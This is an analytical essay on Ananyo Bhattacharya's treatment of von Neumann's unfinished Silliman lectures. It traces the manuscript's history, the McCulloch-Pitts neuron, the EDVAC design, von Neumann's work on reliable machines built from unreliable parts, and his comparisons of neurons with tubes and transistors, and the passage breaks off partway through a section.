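# Ananyo Bhattacharya on von Neumann's "The Computer and the Brain"

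## Bhattacharya's biography and the lectures von Neumann never gave

*The Computer and the Brain* (1958), by John von Neumann, is a short book that compares the electronic computers of the 1950s with the human nervous system. Von Neumann was writing it for a series of lectures at Yale University when he fell ill with cancer. He died in February 1957 without giving the lectures or finishing the manuscript, and Yale published what he had written. Later readers have credited the book with early insight into how brains differ from computers, and sometimes with a role in the origins of artificial intelligence.

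One of those readers is Ananyo Bhattacharya, a science writer based in London. Penguin's author page, *Ananyo Bhattacharya*, lists a physics degree from Oxford and a doctorate from Imperial College London in protein crystallography, the use of X-rays scattered by protein crystals to determine the proteins' shapes. He did medical research in San Diego before working as a journalist at *Nature* and *The Economist*. His biography of von Neumann, *The Man from the Future*, came out in 2021.

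Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a mathematician from Budapest who worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 1933. He came to study the brain through logic and computing. He worked on the logical foundations of mathematics as a student, and the calculations for the atomic bomb drew him to electronic computers during the Second World War. Bhattacharya writes in *How the information age really began*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, that in 1945 von Neumann wrote a design, described in terms of idealised nerve cells, that nearly all computers still follow.

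Bhattacharya's general thesis in the biography is that von Neumann's work looks more far-sighted every year. He writes that it is "tempting to wonder if he was a time traveller", someone who planted ideas because he knew the future would need them. Robinson (2021) quotes the remark in *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*, a review for *Physics World*, just after regretting that von Neumann died before he could take his thinking about brains and computers further.

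The time traveller metaphor combines two claims. The first is that von Neumann saw certain things early. The second, implied by the word "seeding", is that later people got those things from him. A biographer can be right about the first and wrong about the second, perhaps especially when the work is a fragment published after its author's death. *The World John von Neumann Built*, a review in The Nation, compares Bhattacharya's method to billiards, with each of von Neumann's insights a cue ball that scatters a rack of other brilliant minds, and complains that a celebratory tone sometimes crowds out criticism. Its main example is game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation, so the complaint doesn't count directly against Bhattacharya's claims about the brain, but it is a reason to check them.

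The biography has little on the lectures. Bhattacharya arranges the book by field, and none of its eight chapters is named after the brain or the lectures. The lectures seem to belong in the last chapter, "The rise of the replicators", which in the French edition, *L'homme qui venait du futur*, has a subtitle about machines that make machines and machines that make minds. There they would share 68 pages with self-reproducing machines, which probably take up a good part of the space. The introduction has only one sentence on von Neumann's thoughts about brains and computers. In *The Many Worlds of John von Neumann*, Wright's (2023) interview with Bhattacharya, the unfinished brain work took up less than eight minutes of just under two hours.

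Bhattacharya makes large claims for the lectures in the little space he gives them. In an adapted extract from the biography, published by Literary Hub as *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, he writes that they "built a bridge between neuroscience and computer science for the first time". Whether they did depends on their content and on how much of it von Neumann had settled.

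### How the manuscript came about

His widow, Klára von Neumann, one of the first computer programmers, tells the story in her preface to the book. The page *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* in MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history-of-mathematics archive, reprints the preface with some notes on the lecture series.

The Silliman Lectures were founded for a religious purpose, which made them a slightly odd place for a talk about vacuum tubes. They originated in an 1883 bequest, in memory of Hepsa Ely Silliman, for an annual course that would illustrate "the presence and providence, the wisdom and goodness of God". The donor excluded theology from the programme, believing that an orderly account of the facts of nature would serve this purpose better. Lecturers customarily spoke over about two weeks and then turned the manuscript into a book.

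Early in 1955, Yale invited von Neumann to lecture in the spring of 1956. President Eisenhower had just appointed him to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The job was full-time, so he accepted Yale's invitation on condition that he speak for only one week. The written version would cover the subject more fully. He took office at the commission on 15 March 1955 and moved to Washington in May.

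In August von Neumann developed severe pains in his left shoulder, and after surgery his doctors diagnosed bone cancer. He kept working at the Commission by day and began to work systematically on the lectures at night. In late November the doctors found lesions on his spine. By January 1956 he was in a wheelchair, still going to meetings and writing, but cancelling all his other speaking engagements. The lecture committee was asked to cut the week to one or two talks, in the hope that X-ray treatment would strengthen his spine enough for him to travel to New Haven.

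By March that hope had gone. Yale still did not cancel, and offered to have someone else read the lectures if von Neumann could deliver a manuscript. He took the pages with him when he entered Walter Reed Hospital in early April, but after a few more attempts he was too ill to finish it. He died on 8 February 1957. Klára von Neumann dated her preface that September, and the book appeared in May 1958 as volume 36 of the series.

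In *The forgotten Einstein*, an article for *The Spectator*, Bhattacharya calls the work "unfinished deathbed lectures", which doesn't fit this chronology well. Klára von Neumann says her husband wrote most of the text in the "days of uncertainty and waiting" between the diagnosis and the bad news of late November 1955, more than a year before he died, while he held a full-time government post. He added little during his months in hospital. The book reads more like the draft of an overworked man with good reason to hope he would be well enough to give the talks than like the last word that "deathbed" suggests.

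Klára von Neumann and Bhattacharya also explain von Neumann's interest in the brain differently. Klára traces it to engineering. She writes that when her husband and his colleagues designed their computer at Princeton, they tried to imitate some of the known operations of the living brain, which led him to study neurology, seek out neurologists and psychiatrists, and eventually lecture to them. Bhattacharya begins with von Neumann as a boy at the family table in Budapest. He had noticed that babies of different nationalities take about the same time to learn their native languages, and he asked what the brain's own primary language was. Bhattacharya adds that von Neumann was still wrestling with this question on his deathbed.

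The last page of the manuscript gives this some support. There von Neumann suggests that mathematics as people speak it may be a secondary language, built on a "primary language truly used by the central nervous system". This answer, written when he was dying, matches the childhood question almost word for word, which is also a little suspicious. His younger brother Nicholas wrote an account of those mealtime discussions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls Nicholas's efforts to connect them with the later work "slightly strained". The family already knew about that work, which may have shaped how they remembered the question. The two accounts are still compatible, since he could have had the question from boyhood and found a way to pursue it only once he was building computers.

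### What an unfinished text can support

Several kinds of claim about von Neumann's final view are weaker than they look, and the weakest are those based on what the manuscript leaves out. He may have thought a missing subject unimportant, or he may not have reached it.

Quoting the early pages is risky too, because von Neumann planned to revise his claims as he went along, and a sentence there may not be his considered opinion. He opens the part on the brain by saying that the nervous system is "prima facie" (at first sight) digital. Four pages later he warns that this description contains simplifications, and that the nervous system's digital character will stand out less clearly once he has dealt with them. After a first round of comparisons between nerve cells and electronic parts, he calls his conclusions "very much subject to revision" as the discussion goes on.

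The ending is even less developed. In his introduction, von Neumann says what he most wants to show and promises to explain his reasons later. That explanation starts on page 81, and the text stops on page 83 without a concluding chapter. Silliman lecturers turned their manuscripts into finished books after giving their talks, but von Neumann never reached that stage.

The text is still evidence of what von Neumann found plausible in late 1955 and early 1956, and of how far he had got in writing it down. Claims about what he would eventually have concluded are guesses, whether they come from admirers who want him to have foreseen later developments or from critics who fault him for missing them.

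### What he said he was doing

Von Neumann was modest about the project. He wrote that it needed some justification because he was a mathematician, not a neurologist or psychiatrist. He called it an approach toward understanding the nervous system from a mathematician's point of view, but said that even this overstated it. He had "merely a somewhat systematized set of speculations" about how such an approach ought to go, and was trying to guess, from a distance, which mathematical lines of attack looked promising.

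Von Neumann used "mathematical" in a narrower sense than usual. He emphasized logic and statistics, as the basic tools of information theory, and added the practical experience of planning and programming large computers. He would have liked to call that experience a theory of automata ("automata" was his general word for machines and organisms that process information), but he admitted that no such theory existed yet.

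Von Neumann then stated his main aim, which was to learn something about mathematics by studying the brain. He suspected that a deeper mathematical study of the nervous system would change how people understand mathematics, and might even "alter the way in which we look on mathematics and logics proper". He did not list building thinking machines among his purposes. Penguin's blurb for the biography, which is not Bhattacharya's own text, describes him expounding from his deathbed on the limits of brains and computers "and how they might be overcome", but overcoming those limits was not among the aims he set out.

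At the start of the part on the brain, von Neumann gave a more immediate "primary aim", which was to find deeper differences between computers and nervous systems in how they work, control themselves and are organised. He wrote that their similarities were already well known, as were the obvious differences in size and speed. He was therefore mainly interested in how the two differ, although the book is known as a comparison of brain and computer.

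### Digital and analog, serial and parallel, neuron and synapse

An analog machine represents a number by the size of a physical quantity. If a current of three units stands for 3 and a current of four units stands for 4, joining the two wires produces a current of seven units, which is the sum. Any convenient quantity can be used. The differential analyzer, an older calculating machine, represented a number by the angle through which a disk had turned, and it added with the same kind of differential gear found on the back axle of a car. The gear gives half the sum of two rotations, and the designers allowed for this.

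A digital machine represents a number by a combination of distinct markers, as written figures do. A marker may be a pulse on a particular wire, with its presence standing for 1 and its absence for 0. Three such markers allow only eight combinations, so representing the ten decimal digits takes at least four, which allow sixteen. To add two binary digits, the machine writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, and it carries 1 only if both are 1. Thus 1 + 1 gives 0 with 1 to carry, or 10, which is two in binary notation, without any current doubling. Von Neumann thought the radical difference between the two types of machine was that analog machines do arithmetic through physical processes, while digital machines follow strict logical rules.

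Serial machines do one operation after another, and parallel machines do many at once. Von Neumann first applies these terms to the digits of a number. A machine can send a twelve-digit number along twelve channels at the same moment, or along one channel in twelve successive steps. Later he applies them to whole operations. Suppose a machine has to add eight numbers and each adding unit takes two at a time. With one unit, it does seven additions in a row. With four units, it finishes in three rounds, adding four pairs at once, then the two pairs of results, then the last pair. More units can't reduce this to one round, because each round after the first uses the sums from the round before. Von Neumann notes that a parallel scheme cannot always replace a serial one, because some operations depend on the results of others.

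A neuron is a nerve cell with a body and one or more long branches, called axons, along which it sends pulses. Von Neumann describes the pulse as a disturbance of about 50 millivolts that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Its form hardly depends on what triggered it. An adequate stimulus produces the full standard pulse, while an inadequate one causes only a brief disturbance that dies away within a few milliseconds and does not travel down the axon. If a cell responds only to simultaneous pulses from two fibres, for example, one pulse alone has no effect, but two together produce the same standard pulse as any other adequate stimulus. The neuron therefore looks digital at first sight, with a pulse for 1 and no pulse for 0, and von Neumann could class it with the vacuum tube and the transistor as an "active organ", his term for a basic working component.

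A synapse is the contact through which one nerve cell acts on another. Von Neumann uses the word for the special ending of the axon at that point. When a pulse reaches the end of one cell's axon, specific chemicals appear there, and if the next cell fires, it does so within a few ten-thousandths of a second. Whether it fires depends on which pulses arrive at its other synapses and when.

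## The McCulloch-Pitts neuron and von Neumann's machines, 1943 to 1952

When von Neumann described the nerve cell for his Yale audience, he had already been working with a simpler version of it for ten years. That version came from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist who wanted to explain the mind by neural mechanisms. Pitts, then about twenty, had run away from home at 15 and attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling.

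A group of biophysicists in Chicago, which included Pitts, was already doing mathematics on networks of nerve fibres before McCulloch and Pitts published their 1943 paper. Piccinini (2004) points this out in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, because people often cite the 1943 paper as the start of neural network research. The Chicago group used differential equations to describe how often fibres fire. McCulloch and Pitts used logic, because McCulloch had long believed that each pulse amounts to a proposition, roughly that the cell has just received the right input.

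### The neuron of 1943

McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires only if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses, called its threshold, are active together. The only significant delay is at the synapse, so time can advance in equal steps. One active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The structure of the network never changes.

A unit with threshold θ therefore fires at step t + 1 if and only if at least θ of its excitatory inputs and none of its inhibitory inputs fired at step t. A unit with two excitatory inputs, a and b, computes "a and b" if its threshold is 2, because both must fire together, and "a or b" if its threshold is 1, because either is enough. A threshold-1 unit that a excites and b inhibits computes "a and not b".

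Three units are enough to add two binary digits, a and b. Both digits feed into an "or" unit and an "and" unit. The "or" unit excites an output unit of threshold 1, and the "and" unit inhibits it.

| a | b | "or" unit, one step later | "and" unit, one step later | output unit, two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

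The output unit gives the sum digit, and the "and" unit gives the carry.

For networks without loops, McCulloch and Pitts showed how to write a logical formula for when each unit fires, and how to build a network that satisfies a given formula. They drew a small network for each basic connective, and longer formulas need only more of these networks joined together.

Loops are harder because activity can circulate in them indefinitely, so a unit's firing may depend on something that happened long ago. The simplest loop is a unit that excites itself. Once set off, it fires at every later step, so it can serve as a memory for one binary digit. According to Piccinini, the paper's treatment of loops was sketchy and contained errors.

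He also corrects a popular belief, which McCulloch himself encouraged, that the paper proved such networks can compute anything a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is the idealised computer with an unlimited tape that Alan Turing described in 1936.) McCulloch and Pitts only remarked that their networks could do this if someone supplied a tape, and that without one they could do less. They called this "easily shown" but gave no proof. The logician Stephen Kleene later worked out exactly what the networks can do without a tape. Their memory is limited, so a network of fixed size can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in formulas of any length, because it would need to count an unlimited number of open brackets.

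The model also has no rule for learning. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real synapses change with use, but they argued that for any network that changes, a fixed network can behave in the same way. Their argument doesn't explain how a network could get the right connections from experience. Somebody has to work out the formula first and wire the units to match. Machines with trainable connections, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, came later.

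Von Neumann tried to build a learning network from these units. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), from his lectures at the California Institute of Technology, describes a set of counters connected to two inputs, *a* and *b*. After *b* had followed *a* 256 times, the network would produce *b* after every *a*. He called this learning in "the crudest and most inefficient way", and he was right, because the designer had chosen in advance the only thing the network could learn.

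### The EDVAC report

The neuron entered computer design through the EDVAC, the planned successor to the ENIAC, an electronic computer that a team at the Moore School in Philadelphia was building for the US Army. Von Neumann first saw the unfinished ENIAC in August 1944. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, dated 30 June 1945, set out his plan for the new machine.

Von Neumann divided the machine into five parts. The central arithmetic part adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, while the central control keeps the operations in the right order. The memory holds whatever the machine needs during a calculation. The input organ reads information from an outside medium, such as punched cards or magnetic tape, and the output organ writes information back to it.

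Von Neumann listed eight uses for the memory, including storing partial results, tables of functions and the instructions themselves. He found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". This remark contains the idea of the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Engineers now call this design the von Neumann architecture. In Engelsberg Ideas, Bhattacharya identifies its main drawback as the "von Neumann bottleneck". The machine has to fetch instructions and data from memory one after another, which takes much longer than processing them.

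How much of the design was von Neumann's own is disputed. The copies sent to other computer groups had only his name on the title page. The ENIAC's inventors, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, accused him of inflating his contribution and rehashing their work.

Von Neumann used the McCulloch-Pitts neuron as the standard component in his circuit drawings, calling it an "E-element". His adder extends the three-unit network above to include a carry. Three units with thresholds 1, 2 and 3 each receive the two digits and the carry from the previous pair. If the threshold-2 unit fires, there is a new carry. The sum digit is 1 when the number of incoming 1s is odd, which is when the threshold-1 unit fires without the threshold-2 unit, or when the threshold-3 unit fires. The adder's four units can add numbers of any length because the digits of a number arrive one after another on a single line.

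### Why von Neumann wrote about neurons

Bhattacharya writes in an Engelsberg Ideas essay that von Neumann described a computer in this way because he did not want to get bogged down in engineering and because the ENIAC was still confidential.

Von Neumann explained that if he had treated the components as real vacuum tubes, he would have had to settle detailed questions of radio engineering while most of the design was still open. He therefore used a hypothetical element that worked "essentially like a vacuum tube", and stressed that the simplification was temporary.

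Secrecy is a less convincing reason for the neuron notation. Von Neumann does not mention it when he explains his choice, though perhaps he wouldn't have, and Bhattacharya gives no source for it in the essay. The notation would also have hidden little, because von Neumann openly states in the same document that the machine will use vacuum tubes, gives their reaction time as about a microsecond, and allows two tubes for each element. The notation might still have helped him avoid describing the ENIAC's actual circuits.

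Von Neumann may also have thought the comparison was a good one. He wrote that the arithmetic part, the control and the memory correspond to the associative neurons of the human nervous system, and that input and output correspond to the sensory and motor neurons. He did not need to say this for convenience or secrecy. Bhattacharya allows for this possibility when he says that von Neumann, Turing and others thought of computers as electronic brains.

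Bhattacharya then comments that using "brain" or "neuron" of computers today "seems laughably naive", although people readily accept "memory". This is odd, since engineers routinely call their AI systems neural networks. Von Neumann's own use of "neuron" wasn't naive either. In 1945 he listed the features of real nerve cells that he was ignoring, such as fatigue and changes of threshold. In his 1952 lectures, he said that by a neuron he meant a component that "might equally well have been called an electrical relay", not the animal organ. Bhattacharya also describes McCulloch-Pitts neurons as "electronic" versions of a neuron, but in 1943 they were purely mathematical. Von Neumann later proposed building them from vacuum tubes.

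### Notation or design?

Von Neumann gives a full reference to the 1943 paper, and commentators often note that it is the only publication he cites. He based the main design decisions on vacuum tubes, so the lone citation can make the paper's influence on the machine look larger than it was.

Von Neumann begins his argument for binary arithmetic with the vacuum tubes. They are simplest to use with two states, so digits with two values are a natural choice. He adds only afterward that his neuron-like elements lead to the same choice.

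Von Neumann decided on serial operation because tubes are fast. Multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits, or about eight decimal digits, takes 1,000 to 1,500 elementary steps if the machine does them one at a time. Relays that need ten milliseconds per step would take 10 to 15 seconds, so designers of relay machines had good reason to do many steps at once. Tubes that need a microsecond per step would take about a thousandth of a second. He concluded that the machine should have as few parts as possible and avoid simultaneous operations wherever they would require many more parts. The ENIAC had 20 units that could add, while the EDVAC would have one.

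This made the design less like the brain, which has vast numbers of slow cells working together. So did the central clock that would keep all the elements in step. Von Neumann assumed that the nervous system has no such clock, and he called his use of a uniform delay a point of "essential divergence" from it.

Von Neumann did adopt McCulloch and Pitts's method for building any logical function from a few kinds of unit. Piccinini identifies this as the main part of their theory that he used. The method is now part of logic design, the branch of engineering that deals with digital circuits. Von Neumann therefore got more than a notation from the 1943 paper, but he did not get the five parts, the single memory or the serial plan from it.

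Klára von Neumann's remark about imitating the living brain suggests a stronger influence. She knew these machines well, having written the first program to run on the ENIAC after its conversion to a stored-program style. But her remark concerns the later Princeton computer, which began work in 1951, and she doesn't say which of the brain's operations she meant. If she was thinking of all-or-none signals, the 1945 report fits her account, but it doesn't support the idea that von Neumann took the overall organisation of a computer from the brain.

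### Doubts about description

In September 1948 von Neumann spoke at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena to an audience that included McCulloch. The published lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, contains his strongest statement of what neural networks can do and his main doubt about it.

Von Neumann began by defending the simplified neuron. He admitted that real nerve cells respond in a graded way to weak stimuli, and that much of what happens in the body depends on the chemistry of the blood. But vacuum tubes are also continuous devices and behave in an all-or-none way only under the conditions in which engineers normally use them. He asked his listeners to accept the digital neuron on the same terms, as a working hypothesis.

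Von Neumann then told them he thought McCulloch and Pitts had proved that a finite network of these neurons can do anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. This claims more than the 1943 paper had established, and taken literally it is too strong, since some clearly described tasks need unlimited memory. He was more careful in 1952, when he noted that a fixed network has a fixed memory. This limit hardly matters for the behaviour of an animal, whose brain is also finite.

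Von Neumann used the result against people who said the nervous system does things no mechanism could do. If they can specify one of these things exactly, a network for it exists. He still had to ask whether the network would be small enough to fit in the organism, and whether people can put every kind of behaviour into words.

Von Neumann took the recognition of triangles as his example. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise any triangle with straight sides, but the description can be extended to triangles with curved sides, triangles with incomplete sides, and triangles that appear only as shading. The list keeps growing, and it becomes unclear what belongs on it. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of seeing that one thing resembles another, which von Neumann called "visual analogy". He thought the shortest description of this ability might be the wiring of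 the visual part of the brain.

If that is so, the McCulloch-Pitts result is still correct but no longer very useful. An engineer applying it would write the description first and build the network from it, but here no description would be simpler than the network. Von Neumann concluded that logic might have to become more like neurology, rather than the other way round. He offered all this as a suspicion and said that some results in modern logic pointed in this direction, but he did not name them in the lecture.

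The physiologist Ralph Gerard asked afterwards whether there was a catch in the condition about words. Von Neumann answered that it might take 10 or 20 years to describe everything the nervous system visibly does. One could then draw a network that did the same, but he suspected it would be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. "Haven't we lost the true problem in the process?" he asked. He thought the real task was to find a network that would fit inside a skull, run on the body's energy supply and grow under the control of genes.

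In the same discussion, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint, whereas a psychiatrist has to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine".

Von Neumann sounds much more confident in an anecdote from the same year. The physicist E. T. Jaynes heard him give a talk on computers in Princeton, where someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. According to Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003), von Neumann replied that if the questioner told him precisely what a machine could not do, "I can always make a machine which will do just that". Jaynes was an eyewitness, but his book appeared 55 years later, and the quotation may be more polished than what von Neumann said.

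Jaynes takes the reply to mean that the only real obstacle to thinking machines is that people don't know exactly what thinking consists of. That is a fair reading, but in Pasadena von Neumann treated this obstacle as serious. His reply depends on the word "precisely", and he doubted that anyone could describe abilities such as vision that exactly. The anecdote is evidence that he rejected a common argument against thinking machines, but not that he thought he knew how to build one.

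### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

McCulloch and Pitts had left malfunctions out of their theory, but von Neumann worried about them. In Pasadena he had pointed out that a computer may perform a billion steps in which almost any single error can ruin the result, while an organism keeps working despite faults in its parts. In his 1952 lectures, he used the same kind of idealised neuron to examine how far a machine could also tolerate such faults.

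Von Neumann assumed that each unit gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε, independently of the others. Even a small ε is serious over a long run. Take the self-exciting unit that stores one digit. If ρₛ is the probability that it still holds the right value after s steps, then

ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½).

With ε at 1%, a unit that starts out correct has about a 57% chance of being correct after 100 steps, little better than a coin toss.

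His remedy was to run several copies of a machine and take a majority vote. Suppose three copies each fail with probability η, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if at least two of them fail, and the probability of that is

3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

If each copy fails 1% of the time, this comes to about 0.03%. Tripling the equipment reduces the error rate to about a thirtieth of what it was.

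This assumes that the vote itself never goes wrong. But the voting unit is also a neuron, and it also fails with probability ε. The probability of a wrong final answer is then

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With both ε and η at 1%, the error rate after the vote is about 1.03%, slightly worse than that of a single copy without a vote. The last unit in the chain produces the answer, so the answer can't be more reliable than that unit.

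Voting still helps when the copies fail much more often than the voter. If a long calculation fails 10% of the time and the voter fails 1% of the time, three copies reduce the error to about 3.7%. Nine copies with two rounds of voting reduce it to about 1.4%. Further rounds bring the error closer to 1.03% but never below it. If the voting units fail one time in six or more, repeated voting drives the error towards 50%.

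These figures also assume that the copies fail independently and that their outputs would agree if nothing went wrong. To guarantee these conditions throughout a network, von Neumann had to apply the tripling again at every step, and his proof then worked only for units that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Each further step in the longest chain of operations roughly triples the number of units, so ten successive steps would take about 59,000. He called the procedure impractical.

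He avoided relying on a single last unit by using a method he called multiplexing, in which each message travels on a large bundle of lines instead of one. With a thousand lines, for instance, one might count 900 or more active lines as "yes", 100 or fewer as "no", and anything in between as a malfunction. No single unit can then spoil the answer. If the units are reliable enough, the designer can make the probability of error as small as desired by adding more lines.

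Von Neumann still called his treatment of error "unsatisfactory", and he hoped to replace it with a theory modelled on thermodynamics. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch recalls that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. The 1952 results did not settle this for him. McCulloch writes in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann "was unhappy with his findings" because they required neurons better than any he could expect to find in a real brain.

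## What the lectures argue, 1955 to 1957

The first half of *The Computer and the Brain* describes computers. The second half compares the nervous system with them, starting with single nerve cells and ending with the kind of mathematics the brain uses. Much of the argument depends on rough figures, which a reader can check by hand.

Von Neumann begins with the neuron's all-or-none pulse, which makes the nervous system look digital at first sight. He therefore treats the neuron as a component of a digital machine and compares it with the components engineers make.

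### Neurons against tubes and transistors

Von Neumann put a neuron's reaction time at roughly a hundredth of a second. A pulse crosses a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but he also counted recovery time, because a cell that has just fired is fatigued and needs about 0.015 seconds before it can respond normally again. Tubes and transistors, with their recovery time also included, took between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, which made them 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster than neurons.

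Neurons have the advantage in size, and by a much larger factor. The brain's volume is about a litre, or 1,000 cubic centimetres, and von Neumann put the number of neurons at about 10¹⁰ (ten billion), which allows 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres for each. Engineers in the mid-1950s needed a few cubic feet for a few thousand transistors, or between 10 and 100 cubic centimetres for each. The neuron is therefore smaller by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹.

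He gives the same factor for energy. The brain uses about 10 watts, or 10⁻⁹ watts per neuron. A transistor used about a tenth of a watt, 10⁸ times as much as a neuron. A vacuum tube used 5 to 10 watts, which is 5 × 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ times as much as a neuron and five to ten times his upper figure of 10⁹.

By the lower figures, 10⁸ neurons would fit in the space of one transistor, and each would take 10⁴ times as long to act. Together they would therefore perform 10⁸ ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁴ actions in the time the transistor took to perform one. The upper figures give the same answer, 10⁹ ÷ 10⁵. By this measure, which combines speed and size, the brain's components were ten thousand times better than the best artificial ones.

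Von Neumann concluded from these figures that a machine built from small, slow parts should use a great many of them at once, while one built from large, fast parts should use few and keep them busy. He therefore expected large, efficient natural automata to be highly parallel and large, efficient artificial ones to be more serial.

Von Neumann added that the factor of 10⁴ assumes the work can be spread over all the parts. Often it can't, because one step needs the result of another. A parallel machine may then have to solve the problem in a different way, or may not be able to solve it at all. Going from parallel to serial requires the machine to store early results while it works on later ones, so he expected computers to need more memory than brains.

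Three later readings credit von Neumann with a good argument for parallelism that he doesn't make in his part on the brain. In a foreword to the 2012 edition, the inventor Ray Kurzweil says von Neumann reasons that people decide quickly although their neurons are slow, so the brain can't be working through long sequences of steps. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland say much the same in their foreword of 2000, as does Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a summary of the argument. Von Neumann instead infers parallelism from the economics of components, and he later infers from the low precision of the brain's calculations that they are short.

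### Cells that do not fit the simple model

Up to this point von Neumann has treated the neuron as a unit with a threshold, much like the McCulloch-Pitts neuron. He then lists the ways real cells are more complicated.

Many nerve cells have synapses with a large number of other cells, sometimes hundreds. Whether such a cell fires may depend on how many synapses receive pulses, which ones they are, and how they are arranged on its surface. Pulses count as simultaneous if they arrive within a short period of each other, and one that arrives slightly too late may still have a partial effect. Some fibres in the optic nerve respond to a change from darkness to light, and others to a change from light to darkness, rather than to any particular level of light.

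Von Neumann didn't know whether these complications mattered. He thought it conceivable that they had "no useful functional role at all". He also thought they might make the nervous system partly analog, although he still considered it primarily digital.

If a cell responds to particular combinations of synapses, it does more than one basic component could, and von Neumann thought one should then probably count synapses instead of cells. He estimated that this would increase the number of active organs 10 to 100 times. He did not redo the earlier comparison, but if synapses act about as often as neurons, the brain's advantage would rise from 10⁴ to 10⁵ or 10⁶. Even his upper estimate was low by later counts. The Churchlands put the number of synapses at roughly 10¹⁴, which is 10,000 for each of his 10¹⁰ neurons.

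### A memory nobody could find

Von Neumann inferred that the brain has a memory mainly from the fact that every computer needs one. He had no idea where it was, and wrote that people knew as little about it as the Greeks, who suspected that the mind was in the diaphragm.

He estimated its size anyway. A typical receptor, a cell that responds to light, sound or some other stimulus, seemed to take in about 14 distinct impressions a second, which he counted as 14 bits (binary digits). He treated all 10¹⁰ nerve cells as receptors of some kind and took a lifetime of 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds. If the brain never truly forgets anything, it has to store

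14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

The multiplication is correct, but the assumptions are hard to accept. Most nerve cells receive their pulses from other nerve cells, so treating them all as receptors counts the same impression many times. The total also comes to 28 billion bits per neuron. Von Neumann says there is "some evidence" that nothing is truly forgotten, but he doesn't say what that evidence is.

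He then makes a faulty comparison. A large computer of the time had a memory of 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits, so his estimate for the brain is at least 10¹⁴ times larger. He considers this not too far out of line with the brain's lead in active organs. But a large computer had about 10⁴ active organs, so the brain had only 10⁶ times as many, or 10⁸ times with the most generous count of synapses. The memory and organ ratios differ by a factor of more than a million. He would probably have caught the error in revision.

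Kurzweil rejects the estimate in his foreword, although he admires almost everything else in the book. He objects that people remember only a tiny fraction of what happens to them. He thinks they store it as sequences of high-level patterns, such as a recognised word or the judgement that something was funny, rather than as a recording of every input. As an example, he suggests trying to recall the fifth person you passed on a recent walk, or what was in the second shop window. Most people can't, and they largely have to reimagine what they do recall. Kurzweil also thinks that 14 inputs a second is at least a thousand times too low. Correcting that alone would raise the total above 10²³ bits, which makes the assumption of perfect storage even less plausible.

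The passage on where the memory might be has aged better. Von Neumann reports several proposals. The first, which he credits to "various authors", is that frequent use of a nerve cell might lower its threshold, so that it fires more easily afterwards. The connections might also change, so that an axon becomes ineffective if it is disused or gains a lower threshold along its path if it is used often. Other candidates are genes and self-perpetuating chemical states of the body. He does not choose between them. Kurzweil writes that von Neumann "correctly concludes" that neurons can learn patterns from their inputs, but the lectures only list changing thresholds and connections as possibilities.

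Cells that excite each other in a loop can also store information. Von Neumann doubted that the brain relied on such loops, because computer engineers had tried the equivalent and found it extremely expensive. The ENIAC had 22,000 vacuum tubes in all, and its fast memory, kept in pairs of tubes that controlled each other, held less than a thousand bits. Later machines did far better by storing data in magnetic cores or other components quite different from their active organs. By analogy, the brain's memory might not consist of nerve cells at all.

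### Complete codes and short codes

Von Neumann next describes complete codes, which specify everything a machine has to do, using orders that the machine itself obeys. For the nervous system, such a code would specify which pulses appear on which axons and in what sequence.

A short code lets one machine behave as if it were another. Suppose a computer can add but has no order for multiplication. A programmer can give it instructions that detect the order "multiply 6 by 4" and carry it out by adding 6 four times. The user can then write programs as if the machine had an order for multiplication. In von Neumann's description, the machine first checks whether each order has the form of an order for the machine it is imitating, then carries out whichever of its own orders produce the same result.

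Von Neumann credits the principle to Alan Turing, who showed that one machine can imitate any other in this way. The name "short code" came from programmers, who used the method to write shorter instructions. The Churchlands identify complete codes with what programmers now call machine language and short codes with high-level programming languages.

Kurzweil goes further and says that von Neumann uses Turing's result to conclude that a computer can simulate a brain. The lectures do not make this argument, though one could make it if the brain is a machine in Turing's sense. Von Neumann needs short codes for a different purpose, which becomes clear only on his last page. The website History of Information suggests that his remarks on code and language were the groundwork for a third part of the book. This would explain why he introduces the codes, drops them for nine pages and returns to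 them in the final paragraph.

### Why long calculations need precise numbers

The strongest argument in the lectures starts from the puzzle of why computers of the 1950s typically worked to ten or twelve decimal places. Engineers' data are rarely accurate to better than one part in a thousand or ten thousand, and their answers don't need to be more accurate than that.

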